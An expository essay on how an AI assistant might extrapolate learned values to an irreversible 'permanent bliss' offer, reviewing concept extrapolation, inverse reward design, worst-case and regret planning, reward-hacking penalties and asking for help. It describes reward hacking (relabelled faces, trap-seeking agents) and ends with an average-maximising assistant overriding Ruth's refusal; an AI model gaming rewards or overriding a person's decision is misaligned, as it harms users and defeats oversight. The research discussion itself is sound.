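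He also leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. Ruth might turn down the procedure because she expects the pleasure to grow dull. Under the terms of the offer, it wouldn't, so the assistant would have to decide whether to predict her actual refusal or what she would want if she believed the terms.

### Extending a concept

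Another approach is to ask what "happy" or "a good life for Ruth" means once bliss is possible. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes how concepts can stop applying clearly when the world changes or when a system learns more about it. He calls this "model splintering", and he calls extending the concept to the new situation "concept extrapolation".

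Armstrong's standard example is a set of pictures of faces. The smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the unsmiling ones have "sad". A system earns reward for pictures labelled happy. As long as the word and the smile always go together, it makes no difference which of them the reward is about. Then the system becomes able to change the text, and it can write "happy" across a miserable face. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the two features no longer always go together and to produce several candidates for what its reward could mean. His group published a benchmark that tests for this.

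Unlabelled data can help a system decide how many candidate features to consider. Armstrong's group looked at pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two features that distinguish the pictures, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would work just as well, so there are really hundreds. Armstrong found that unlabelled pictures can narrow them down. If the system sees many pictures of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If it sees digits whose left and right halves have been swapped around, other features become useful. Unlabelled pictures can therefore show where a concept splits, but the system still needs other information to tell which part people had in mind.

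Armstrong says that when a concept in physics changes, the old concept often has only one real inheritor. Energy is an example, since its meaning changed a little with relativity. Temperature has at least two inheritors, because physicists now define it through energy and entropy, while people still talk about how hot something feels. In his moral example, the men who wrote "all men are created equal" didn't intend votes for women, but he sees a fairly straight line from that sentence to the suffragettes and counts it as a successful extension.

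"Happy" looks more like "temperature" than like "energy". For most of Ruth's life, feeling good and having a life that went well by her own standards have gone together closely enough that one word could cover both. Permanent bliss would separate them. Each is a natural continuation of what people meant by the word, and people may well disagree about which is better. A physicist can use one meaning of "temperature" at work and the other in everyday conversation, but Ruth's assistant can't switch between meanings of "happy" in this way, because it has to make a single decision about whether to book the procedure.

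The faces are also easier because the designer can look at a few of the mixed pictures and say that smiles were the point. Armstrong hopes that something similar will help with a system trained on videos of happy people. The hypothesis that best fits its training data is that the reward is for the videos themselves, and a system acting on that hypothesis would fill the universe with videos. He strongly believes, though he hasn't proved it, that "real people being happy" would be among the next-best hypotheses and fairly easy to find. Even if he is right, real people in permanent bliss would fit that description, at least on one reading of "happy", so ruling out the videos doesn't solve the assistant's problem.

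Armstrong thinks no theory shows that concept extrapolation can be done or that it must fail, and he finds it easy to construct toy examples where it succeeds and others where it fails. It fails mainly when there are too many options and a bad decision would do too much harm. Permanent bliss may have only a handful of plausible readings, but choosing the wrong one would be very harmful.

We can also easily overestimate how well our concepts extend to new cases. If someone asks Ruth whether a strange new way of living counts as flourishing, she will probably imagine it and notice whether it seems good to her. The word seems to apply effortlessly because she consults her own reactions each time. A system that has only learned which past lives people called flourishing doesn't have access to those reactions, and may apply the word in ways she would find bizarre.

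### Borrowing common sense from language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people mean and want, and some recent systems use them to fill this gap. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has watched a person pack a paintbrush in a bag and then encounters objects it has never handled. A system that compares pictures will pack a dish scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush, while one that compares words will pack a toothbrush. The person wanted art supplies, so the robot should pack the modelling clay.

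GIFT shows a language model what the person did alongside behaviour the person didn't prefer, and prompts it to infer the intention that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intention. The system treats a relevant object as the matching object from training, for example modelling clay as a paintbrush. It treats an irrelevant object as a distractor. The reward function doesn't change, and it scores the new scene as though the old objects were in it.

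Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. It picked which of two movements the person would prefer more accurately than the next best method, by about 7 per cent on the two simpler tasks and 20 per cent on the two harder ones. In the simulations, the preferences came from a reward function the researchers had written, so these results are better evidence that GIFT can recover a known intention than that it can find out what real people want. GIFT also did well with a physical robot arm on two of the tasks.

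If Ruth's assistant worked like this, its judgment of bliss would depend heavily on how it described her intention. If it chose "arrange things that Ruth enjoys", it would judge bliss relevant and match it to something on her record, perhaps a weekend at a spa. It would then value bliss exactly as much as the weekend, although bliss lasts thirty years and she can't leave it. If it chose "help Ruth keep up with her friends and family", it would treat bliss as a distractor. Both descriptions fit fifteen years of bookings quite well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models may vary unpredictably in how abstractly they describe an intention, and that GIFT does not yet measure its confidence or abstain when it is unsure. This is a minor fault in a robot handling a bag of art supplies, but it matters more when the choice can't be reversed.

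One could also skip the reward function and use a language model to predict what Ruth would say. The model receives some of her earlier survey answers, or a long interview with her, and predicts her answer to a new question. Researchers can check such predictions against people's actual answers. The method would be most valuable for people who can't answer for themselves, and de Font-Reaulx mentions work by Earp and colleagues on predicting the preferences of incapacitated patients.

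A language model could easily produce an answer about permanent bliss. Nobody has lived through it, but people have long written about pleasure machines and happiness drugs in novels, philosophy papers and online arguments, so the question isn't really new to a system trained on text. This makes the model's answer more credible as a prediction of what Ruth would say, but not as evidence of what she would choose. Everything people have written about accepting or refusing permanent bliss is stated preference, which can differ from the choices people make when the consequences are real.

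The writers are also an unrepresentative sample. A novel about endless pleasure usually needs something to go wrong, and philosophers often bring up pleasure machines to argue against hedonism. When a model has little information about Ruth, its prediction will probably rely on what such writers have written. Even a perfect prediction of her answer would only give the assistant information it could have gotten by asking her.

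### How a person wants the gaps filled

So far the assistant has been trying to work out what bliss is worth to Ruth. It could instead learn how she wants it to handle options whose worth to her is unclear. Some researchers call these preferences about extrapolation "meta-preferences". This method has an advantage over the others because the record contains relevant evidence. Ruth has never experienced anything like permanent bliss, but she has dealt with many other things that were new to her at the time.

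Suppose Ruth waits a year before buying any new gadget. She had laser eye surgery only after two friends had been pleased with theirs, and she lets her sister decide when an investment is too complicated for her. From cases like these, an assistant could learn that Ruth likes to try things first, trusts the experience of people like her, and would rather hand over a decision than guess. These habits would be enough to decide what to do about a new kind of hearing aid. The assistant would arrange a month's trial and wouldn't need to predict how much she would like the hearing aid.

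The same habits give odd results for permanent bliss. She can't try it first, because a trial that ends isn't permanent. She could wait for her friends to have it, but they would presumably all be delighted afterwards, even any who would have been horrified beforehand by what they were about to become. Her sister has no more experience of it than she does.

Ruth may also have a more general preference that her assistant not take her into situations her preferences don't cover. Many people would probably agree to this if asked. It would protect her from a system that searches for whatever strange outcome its model of her scores highest, and it would count against the procedure. But a strict version would also count against many new medicines and technologies, because new situations keep arising that nobody's preferences were formed for. A looser version would need a limit on how strange a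 situation could be. To apply that limit, the assistant would need to measure how far bliss lies from everything Ruth knows, and nobody had a reliable measure of this kind in the BART constant and spa weekend examples.

It also matters which preferences the system extends first. Armstrong mentions that one could extend people's ordinary preferences and then fit the result to their meta-preferences, or settle the meta-preferences first and make the ordinary ones conform. He doesn't know which would work better, and expects that some of these approaches may fail immediately. Suppose extending Ruth's ordinary preferences suggests a 55 per cent chance that she would want the procedure, but she has also said she never wants anyone to act on a guess about her in something permanent. An assistant that starts with her ordinary preferences and treats the remark as one more consideration might book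 the procedure, while one that starts with the remark would disregard the estimate.

This approach leads to a regress, because Ruth's attitudes to new things come from gadgets, surgery and investments, and applying them to bliss is another extrapolation. If she was thinking of her pension when she made the remark about guesses, she may not have meant it to apply to a lifetime of happiness. Still, the assistant can follow a rule such as "ask me before you do anything permanent" without assigning a value to bliss.

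## Acting cautiously when the learned values may be wrong

Ruth's assistant can act sensibly without knowing what bliss is worth to her, as long as its uncertainty affects its decisions. One way to account for that uncertainty is conservative extrapolation, which treats an unfamiliar option as no better than the less favourable readings of the data allow. This makes a system hold back from harmful options it has no evidence about, but also from wonderful ones, which matters a great deal if the person's present life is bad.

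### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents an early version of this idea. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favours dirt, but the robot then encounters lava, which she had not considered. The reward her function gives lava is therefore accidental, and a robot that maximises the function as written may drive into it.

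Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward function that produces good behaviour, by her own true standards, on the maps she has in mind. Let *w* be her true weights on the different kinds of ground and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down. The robot's belief about *w* is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

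Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each kind of ground a robot would cross if it followed $\tilde w$ on the training map. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and *P*(*w*) is the robot's prior probability for *w*. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written.

No journey on the training map crosses lava, so the formula multiplies the weight on lava by zero in the numerator and in every term of *Z*. The result is the same whether Alice's true weight on lava is +5 or −500, which leaves the robot exactly as uncertain about that weight as it was before. The robot becomes less uncertain about grass, because a designer who liked grass would probably have written something else. Ruth's holidays left the assistant similarly uncertain about pleasure and engagement, but the robot has the advantage that its calculation shows which weights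 it has no evidence about.

Computing *Z* is hard because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different reward function. In one shortcut from the paper, the robot assumes it has watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's function produces on the training map, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They compared the share of runs in which a literal robot and a cautious one touched lava. The cautious robot sampled reward functions from its belief and planned for the worst of them.

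In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of ground, including lava. The literal robot went through lava that lay on its route, and the cautious robot went round it. A second version, closer to the case of permanent bliss, gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training, much as pleasure and engagement agreed in Ruth's record. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. An assistant built the same way would look for lives in which Ruth has both pleasure and engagement.

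The other two versions gave the robot 50 raw numbers for each square instead of indicators. In one of them, the researchers fitted a linear reward model to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The examples included no lava, so the model's output for lava was arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava, and the results were much like those with indicators.

In the other version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. It had no category for lava, so it had to give lava squares one of these labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target. Every method did worse in this version, including the cautious one. The cautious method made its inferences from the classifier's labels, which left out much of the evidence that lava was unusual.

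A learned reward model returns a number for any input, and a meaningless number looks like a reliable one. The classifier version shows that caution can fail for the same reason. Suppose Ruth's assistant classifies the procedure as a "wellness treatment" before estimating its value. She may then like wellness treatments under every hypothesis the assistant has about her, in which case planning for the worst hypothesis would not protect her.

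### Averages, worst cases and baselines

Uncertainty affects a decision only if the planner takes it into account. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that only pleasure counts, 0.3 to the hypothesis that pleasure and engagement count equally, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that only engagement counts. Bliss is worth 10, 5 and 0 on these hypotheses respectively, so its average value is 7.5. Her present life is worth 6 on all three, so an assistant that maximises the average accepts bliss on her behalf.

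Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty the robot computed. The average weights are 0.75 on pleasure and 0.25 on engagement. An assistant certain of those weights would also value bliss at 7.5 and accept. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that minimising the average loss over many reward functions gives the same plan as using their average reward function.

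Averaging isn't reckless, though, because it accounts for how bad the bad case is. If the third hypothesis put bliss at −100, the average would drop to −2.5 and the assistant would refuse. But the decision depends on the hypotheses' probabilities, which can't be learned from Ruth's record.

The cautious robot in Lavaland chooses the plan whose worst case is best:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

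where ξ is a plan and the minimum runs over the sampled reward functions. Bliss has a worst case of 0 and Ruth's present life has a worst case of 6, so the assistant refuses.

The robot can take the minimum once for the whole plan or, more strictly, separately at each step. Suppose Ruth could have a lazy day at (8, 3) and then a busy one at (3, 8), or two ordinary days at (5, 5). If the assistant judges whole plans, it chooses the mixed pair, which totals 11 on every hypothesis, while the ordinary pair totals 10. If it judges each day by its own worst case, it chooses the ordinary pair, because the mixed pair scores only 3 + 3 = 6. The stricter version worked better in Lavaland. The researchers suspect that this was because their sample of reward functions represented the robot's belief imperfectly.

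Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, the outcome against which the system compares an uncertain option. Adding a constant to every score under one hypothesis doesn't change that hypothesis's predictions, as with the choice formula. It doesn't affect which option has the highest average score either, because it raises every option's average equally. But it can change which option a worst-case planner chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with two actions. If the designer happens to set the second action's features to zero, the robot will always choose that action unless the first is better under every reward function it considers.

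The choice of zero point also changes the assistant's decision for Ruth, even though the three hypotheses about her stay the same. If her present life is the zero point, bliss scores +4, −1 and −6 on the three hypotheses, and the assistant refuses bliss because its worst score is −6. If bliss is the zero point, her present life scores −4, +1 and +6, and the assistant chooses bliss because the worst score for her present life is −4.

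Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. The first is the robot's starting state, which tends to make the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second is the average journey in training, which makes the robot try to recreate familiar conditions. The third compares each plan with everything else the robot could do under the same reward function. The average training journey worked best. They think this was because the test maps were so similar to the training map that a familiar sort of route usually existed. They expect the right baseline to vary with the situation.

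### When the present life is bad

Suppose the assistant also works for Owen, who has had severe pain and depression for twenty years, and whose life scores (1, 1). Relative to that life, bliss scores +9, +4 and −1. The average is +6.5, but the worst case is −1, so an assistant that plans for the worst case and uses his present life as the baseline refuses bliss for him too.

With this baseline, the assistant accepts only if bliss is at least as good as the present life on every hypothesis. The size of the possible gain does not matter, and in principle neither do the probabilities of the hypotheses. In practice the probabilities do matter, because the planner looks at only a sample of reward functions, and the sample size determines how unlikely a danger must be before the assistant overlooks it. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried samples of 10 and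 of 100. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 is missing from about 35 per cent of samples of 10, but from only about one in 38,000 samples of 100. Owen's assistant would therefore accept about a third of the time with the smaller sample and almost never with the larger one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this kind of caution would make their robot avoid "a giant pot of gold" just as it avoids lava. Liampas describes a similar effect on a 12 × 12 grid as "blindness to success". While the planners were unsure of the reward function, the cautious ones kept to very safe routes that earned much less reward, and in some cases stayed close to the start.

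In those experiments, the loss from caution disappeared once the planner had learned the reward function from a simulated person's answers. There is no reason to expect the same for Owen's assistant, because it can't learn how much he values bliss by observing more of his ordinary choices.

### Counting what refusal costs

A worst-case planner can also account for what Owen loses by staying as he is. The worst-case methods that Lazzati and Metelli review do this by measuring regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one available under the same hypothesis. They choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

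| Decision | Regret if only pleasure counts | Regret if both count equally | Regret if only engagement counts | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth accepts | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Ruth refuses | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Owen accepts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Owen refuses | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Under this rule, the system refuses for Ruth and accepts for Owen. The Lavaland baseline that compares a plan with everything else available gives the same two results, because it subtracts a number close to the best option's score. So a system can be cautious without automatically favouring the present state.

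However, Lazzati and Metelli prove that if rewards have no upper or lower limit, every possible plan can have infinite worst-case regret, in which case the rule rates all plans as equally bad and gives no basis for choosing between them. In their example, a person always takes the same action in a familiar state. The system then has to act in a new environment, where a different action leads to a state she could never reach before. Her behaviour is consistent with the new state having any reward *k*, however large, so staying with the old action could forgo any amount of reward. It is also consistent with the old action having a reward of *k*, so switching could forgo just as much.

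Owen's record doesn't limit the value of bliss either, so his assistant would face the same problem. The usual solution is to restrict rewards to a range such as −1 to 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias this introduces compared with another range. In the table, Owen risks only 1 point by accepting because no life can score below 0. If the scale went lower and one hypothesis put bliss at −20, he would risk 21 points by accepting and 9 by refusing, and the verdict would change.

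### Reward centroids

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, which they see as a compromise between arbitrary optimism and excessive pessimism. They average over a limited set of reward functions, chosen so that no pattern of behaviour is likelier than another before the data arrive. They call the result a reward centroid. For a person who always does what is best for her, it gives 1 to each action she took and 0 to the actions she could have taken in the same states but didn't. For states where the data never include her, their algorithm gives every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions.

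With five possible actions, bliss would be worth 0.2 a step and Ruth's ordinary routine 1 a step, so the assistant would refuse to give her bliss. The 0.2 reflects only the number of actions. The assistant would also refuse for Owen. The centroid depends on which states he was in and what he did there, and he gets the same 1 for each action when doing his best in terrible circumstances as Ruth does when doing her best in pleasant ones.

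The formulas for people who choose with some randomness assume that the person reaches every state. If a state is missing from the data anyway, the algorithms give it the lowest score they can, because they use logarithms of frequencies and replace zeros with a small positive number to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. An assistant could therefore refuse bliss simply because of this replacement.

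These methods only work in small worlds with a finite list of states, and Lazzati and Metelli tested them on 10 × 10 grids. When they reversed the controls in the new grid, the methods still produced a plan aimed at repeating the person's earlier actions. That makes sense for a system meant to carry on as before, but it doesn't help Owen decide whether to carry on.

### Penalties for uncertainty

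Another approach keeps the average but lowers it when the system is unsure. Liampas subtracted the variance of the possible rewards, multiplied by a coefficient of 1 or 100. The coefficient of 1 did better than 100 and better than the two worst-case planners.

Across the three hypotheses, the value of bliss has a variance of 11.25 for both Ruth and Owen. The average gain is 1.5 for Ruth and 6.5 for Owen, so a coefficient between about 0.13 and 0.58 leads to refusing bliss for her and accepting it for him. These decisions seem reasonable, but the method gives the designer no reason to choose a coefficient in that range. A coefficient of 1 leads to refusing it for both. Rating lives out of 100 instead of 10 would make the same coefficient ten times as strict, because variance is measured in squared points.

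Penalizing variance also penalizes the chance of an unusually good result. Liampas warns that a system with a very large penalty could choose a harmful action because it was certain of the result. Even with a coefficient of 1, bliss scores −4.75 for Owen, so the system would instead choose a treatment certain to make his life 1 point worse if that were the only alternative.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the average instead of subtracting from it:

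$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here μ is the average of several value estimates that the system learns side by side, σₘ is how much those estimates disagree, and σₕ is how much human raters disagree. λ, α and β set the strength of the discount, and Singha used λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5.

Singha tested this on grids containing traps, which paid a tempting reward but went against the true objective. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, the system visited traps 274 times in the last 100 rounds of training, 93.6 per cent less than the roughly 4,290 visits by a standard learner. Another table in the paper gives 10 and 141 visits for the same grid size and number of rounds, so the relative improvement is probably more reliable than the counts. A method that penalises actions outside its training data made about 4,367 visits, slightly more than the standard learner.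 It did not help against traps that the system had already visited many times.

In another comparison, discounting rewards for uncertainty cut trap visits from about 16 to almost none. Agents that measured the uncertainty but didn't use it to discount rewards still made 13 to 15 visits, which supports Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' point about averaging. The true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, so the system mostly avoided harm without achieving much.

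The test conditions were quite favourable to the method. One of Singha's three simulated raters gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so disagreement helped to mark where the traps were. Singha notes that learned estimates can falsely agree with one another, and relies on disagreement among raters to catch such cases. But real raters may also agree on a mistake. If people who had never felt permanent bliss all misjudged it in the same way, the formula would not detect the error.

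The formula also has trouble with refusal. Bliss offers an average gain of 1.5 for Ruth and 6.5 for Owen over their present lives. Dividing these gains by a number larger than 1 shrinks them but leaves them positive, so the assistant would accept for both, however unsure it was. If it instead used the original scores and ignored disagreement among raters, it would reduce the value of bliss from 7.5 to about 1.7. That is less than the 6 for Ruth's present life but more than the 1 for Owen's, so it would refuse for her and accept for him. As with worst-case planning, the decision depends on where the designer sets zero.

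Singha considers it an advantage that the discount never turns a positive value negative, because this keeps learning stable. But when the baseline is the person's present life, the assistant refuses only options with negative values, so the discount can never make it refuse an option with a positive average. The division also makes options with a negative average look better. An uncertain harm of −10, divided by 4, becomes −2.5 and scores higher than a certain harm of −3. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive averages.

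### Whether refusing is the cautious choice

There is a good case for leaving Owen as he is, at least for now. If he refuses today, he can still accept next year, while acceptance is final. The scores in the example leave this out, so they understate the case for waiting.

An assistant that refuses bliss can still help him in other ways. A treatment that raised his life from (1, 1) to (6, 6) would be worth +5 on every hypothesis, so even the strictest worst-case planner would arrange it. An assistant that maximised the average would prefer bliss, at +6.5, to this cure. That seems wrong, because the extra 1.5 points depend on guessed probabilities, while the cure would work whichever hypothesis was true.

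A very high score can be a reason for suspicion. In one of Singha's tests, simulated walkers trained by standard methods reached scores of about 350, while a reference walker trained to move steadily averaged about 108. Singha attributes the high scores to the walkers exploiting quirks of the simulated physics. Similarly, if an option scores far above everything familiar, the score may come from a fault in the assistant's model of Owen. But a very high score is weaker evidence against bliss than against most options, because bliss is intensely pleasant by definition and should score highly if pleasure matters to him.

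One argument against waiting is that Owen is in pain while he waits, and scoring his present life as zero leaves that pain out of the comparison. A robot that stops on a dirt square in Lavaland, by contrast, is safe and loses only the reward for reaching the target. If Owen has thirty years left, or about 11,000 days, he loses 99,000 points by refusing if only pleasure counts, and 11,000 by accepting if only engagement counts.

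Taking the current state as the baseline also makes the verdict depend on which state a person happens to be in. Suppose that, contrary to the terms of the offer, bliss were reversible, and Owen had woken up in it after an operation. The assistant would now refuse to return him to his old life, since he could lose 9 points. It would leave Ruth in bliss too, if the same thing had happened to her. What is good for either of them surely doesn't depend on which state they woke up in, so this rule has a status quo bias, which means it favours the present state because it is the present state.

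The argument that Owen can always accept later also has a limit. Waiting is valuable if the assistant will learn something that could change the decision. If it won't, the same argument will apply every year, and Owen will remain in misery until he dies. A cure might be found first, but someone who has already tried every available treatment may have little reason to expect one.

Refusing is fairly easy to defend in Ruth's case, because her life is good on all three hypotheses and she risks less by refusing than by accepting. In Owen's case, a rule that refuses because of one unlikely loss of 1 point is hard to call cautious. Minimising regret seems a better guide, though it depends on how bad the assistant thinks bliss could be. Refusing on his behalf would be more reasonable as a temporary measure while the assistant tried to find out more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a similar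 view of their robot, and expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to dealing with badly specified goals.

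## When to ask first, and what an unreliable answer is worth

An assistant that holds off on bliss until it knows more needs some way of learning more. With most uncertain options it could experiment, for example by booking Ruth one aisle seat and seeing whether she minds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why experiments can't settle irreversible choices. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in its experience distinguishes them. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, but avoiding it risks missing permanent high reward. No learning method can guarantee a good result without some further assumption.

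Ruth is slightly better placed, because she can also stay as she is. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study this kind of choice with an agent that, in each round, either abstains for a reward of exactly 0 or commits to an action whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Similar situations have similar rewards, so the agent can safely commit in situations close to those it knows. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no method can do well.

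An example with 100 rounds shows why. Committing is worth either +1 every time or −99 every time, with equal probability, and abstaining doesn't reveal which. An agent that never commits averages 50 points less than one that knew the answer, while an agent that commits even once averages at least 49.5 less. Liaw and Plaut conclude that an agent in this position should always abstain. They cap rewards but not losses because, they say, a single action rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. Permanent bliss could be an exception, and the case for abstaining would be weaker without the cap.

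### Learning from a mentor

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to learn which actions are dangerous by trying them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that in each round either acts on its own or asks a human mentor, who demonstrates what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99 per cent safe in each of 100 rounds has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

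Advice is only useful beyond the case at hand if it carries over to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that it does, and call the assumption local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here π^m(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe in round *t*. The left side is how much that probability changes in situation *x* if one copies what the mentor would do in another situation *x′* instead. This change can't exceed a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. For instance, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

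Even with this assumption, an agent that seldom asks can be almost certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the rest. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it. In the worst case, catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of rounds grows and the share in which the agent asks falls to zero.

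The agent does far better if the mentor decides by a rule from a family that standard methods can learn. It then predicts what she would do and follows the prediction, but asks her whenever the nearest relevant example is too far away. Plaut and colleagues prove that both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks fall towards zero over time. "Regret" here means the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and the mentor's own chance may be lower than the best possible.

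Plaut and colleagues later extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible actions. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare how much reward each collects. Some earlier work judged an agent only on the states it had reached. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell performs perfectly, because nothing it does there matters. A designer who judged Ruth's assistant only by how it treated her after the procedure would make the same mistake.

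The number of questions in this extension grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent would ask in about 3 per cent of a million rounds with one feature and 53 per cent with ten. The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

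Ruth's assistant can easily ask her once about the procedure, and under the method it would ask, because bliss is far from every case on her record. But the method guarantees only that the assistant does nearly as well as its mentor, and Ruth has no experience of permanent bliss either. If she would wrongly refuse it, an assistant that wrongly refused on her behalf would match her choice and so have no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

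An agent can sometimes outperform its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent eventually achieves the best possible reward, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. This works when the mentor makes many decisions and the agent can learn from the occasional good one. But Ruth would decide about bliss only once, and accepting it to show the agent what to do would itself be the irreversible action.

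### What an answer is worth

Ruth may need months to reach an answer, and economists have a method for deciding whether such a delay is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both found that the chance of learning more later is an additional reason to wait. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

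The calculation for Ruth uses the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the hypotheses that only pleasure counts, that both count equally, and that only engagement counts. Accepting bliss now is worth 7.5 on average and never accepting is worth 6. If Ruth could give a perfectly reliable answer, she would accept only under the first hypothesis:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 6 = 8.4$$

So a perfect answer is worth 0.9 points more than accepting now. If it takes a year to arrive and Ruth lives to ninety-eight, she spends one of her remaining forty years at 6 and the others at an average of 8.4, for an overall average of 8.34. With thirty years left, the overall average is 8.32. An assistant that maximises the average should therefore be prepared to wait up to fifteen of the forty years for a perfect answer.

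Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out a two-period model that shows where the gain from waiting comes from. Acting now brings a benefit *B* in the first period. In the second period, acting turns out well with probability *p* and otherwise brings a loss *c*. If acting looks worthwhile on average, the quasi-option value is (1 − *p*)*c*, the expected later loss that the decision-maker can avoid by waiting to find out. Waiting is better if this exceeds *B*, the benefit given up.

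If we add up Ruth's points year by year, *B* is the average gain of 1.5 in the first year. The expected loss is 0.9 points a year for the next thirty-nine years, or 35.1 in total. Waiting is therefore better by 33.6 points, which is the difference between 8.34 and 7.5 points a year over forty years. The quasi-option value is the larger number, 35.1, because it compares waiting for an answer with waiting without one. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) likewise distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

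Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to clear up a confusion in an article by another economist, Freeman. Waiting can be wrong even when quasi-option value is positive, because the benefit forgone may be larger. Arrow and Fisher had already pointed out that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that the decision-maker still has to weigh the remaining benefits against the costs.

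By this calculation, Owen, whose present life scores (1, 1), should not wait a year for an answer. He would gain from bliss under the first two hypotheses and lose only under the third, so deciding after a perfect answer has an expected score of 7.6, only 0.1 more than accepting immediately. Over the same forty years, waiting a year for that answer loses 6.5 points in the first year and gains an expected 3.9 points later, so his yearly average falls from 7.5 to about 7.44. He should wait at most about seven months, even for a perfect answer.

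### When the answer may be wrong

Nobody can answer perfectly about an experience unlike any other. Let *q* be the probability that Ruth gives the right answer, and suppose for now that she is equally reliable whether the right answer is yes or no. If the assistant always does what she says, the average result is

$$0.6\,[10q + 6(1-q)] + 0.3\,[6q + 5(1-q)] + 0.1\,[6q] = 5.1 + 3.3q$$

The result for Owen is 0.9 + 6.7*q*. Accepting without asking is worth 7.5 for either of them.

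| Probability that the answer is right | Ruth: do as she says | Owen: do as he says | Either: accept without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.75 | 4.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.41 | 5.59 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.07 | 6.93 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

For Ruth, following the answer is better than accepting without asking only if *q* is above about 0.73. Below that, an assistant that maximises the average arranges the procedure even if she refuses. For example, if *q* is 0.7 and she says no, the assistant's probability that only pleasure counts falls from 60 to 39 per cent. It now estimates that she would probably be worse off in bliss, but the possible gain of 4 points keeps the average at 6.2, just above her present 6, so it overrides her refusal.

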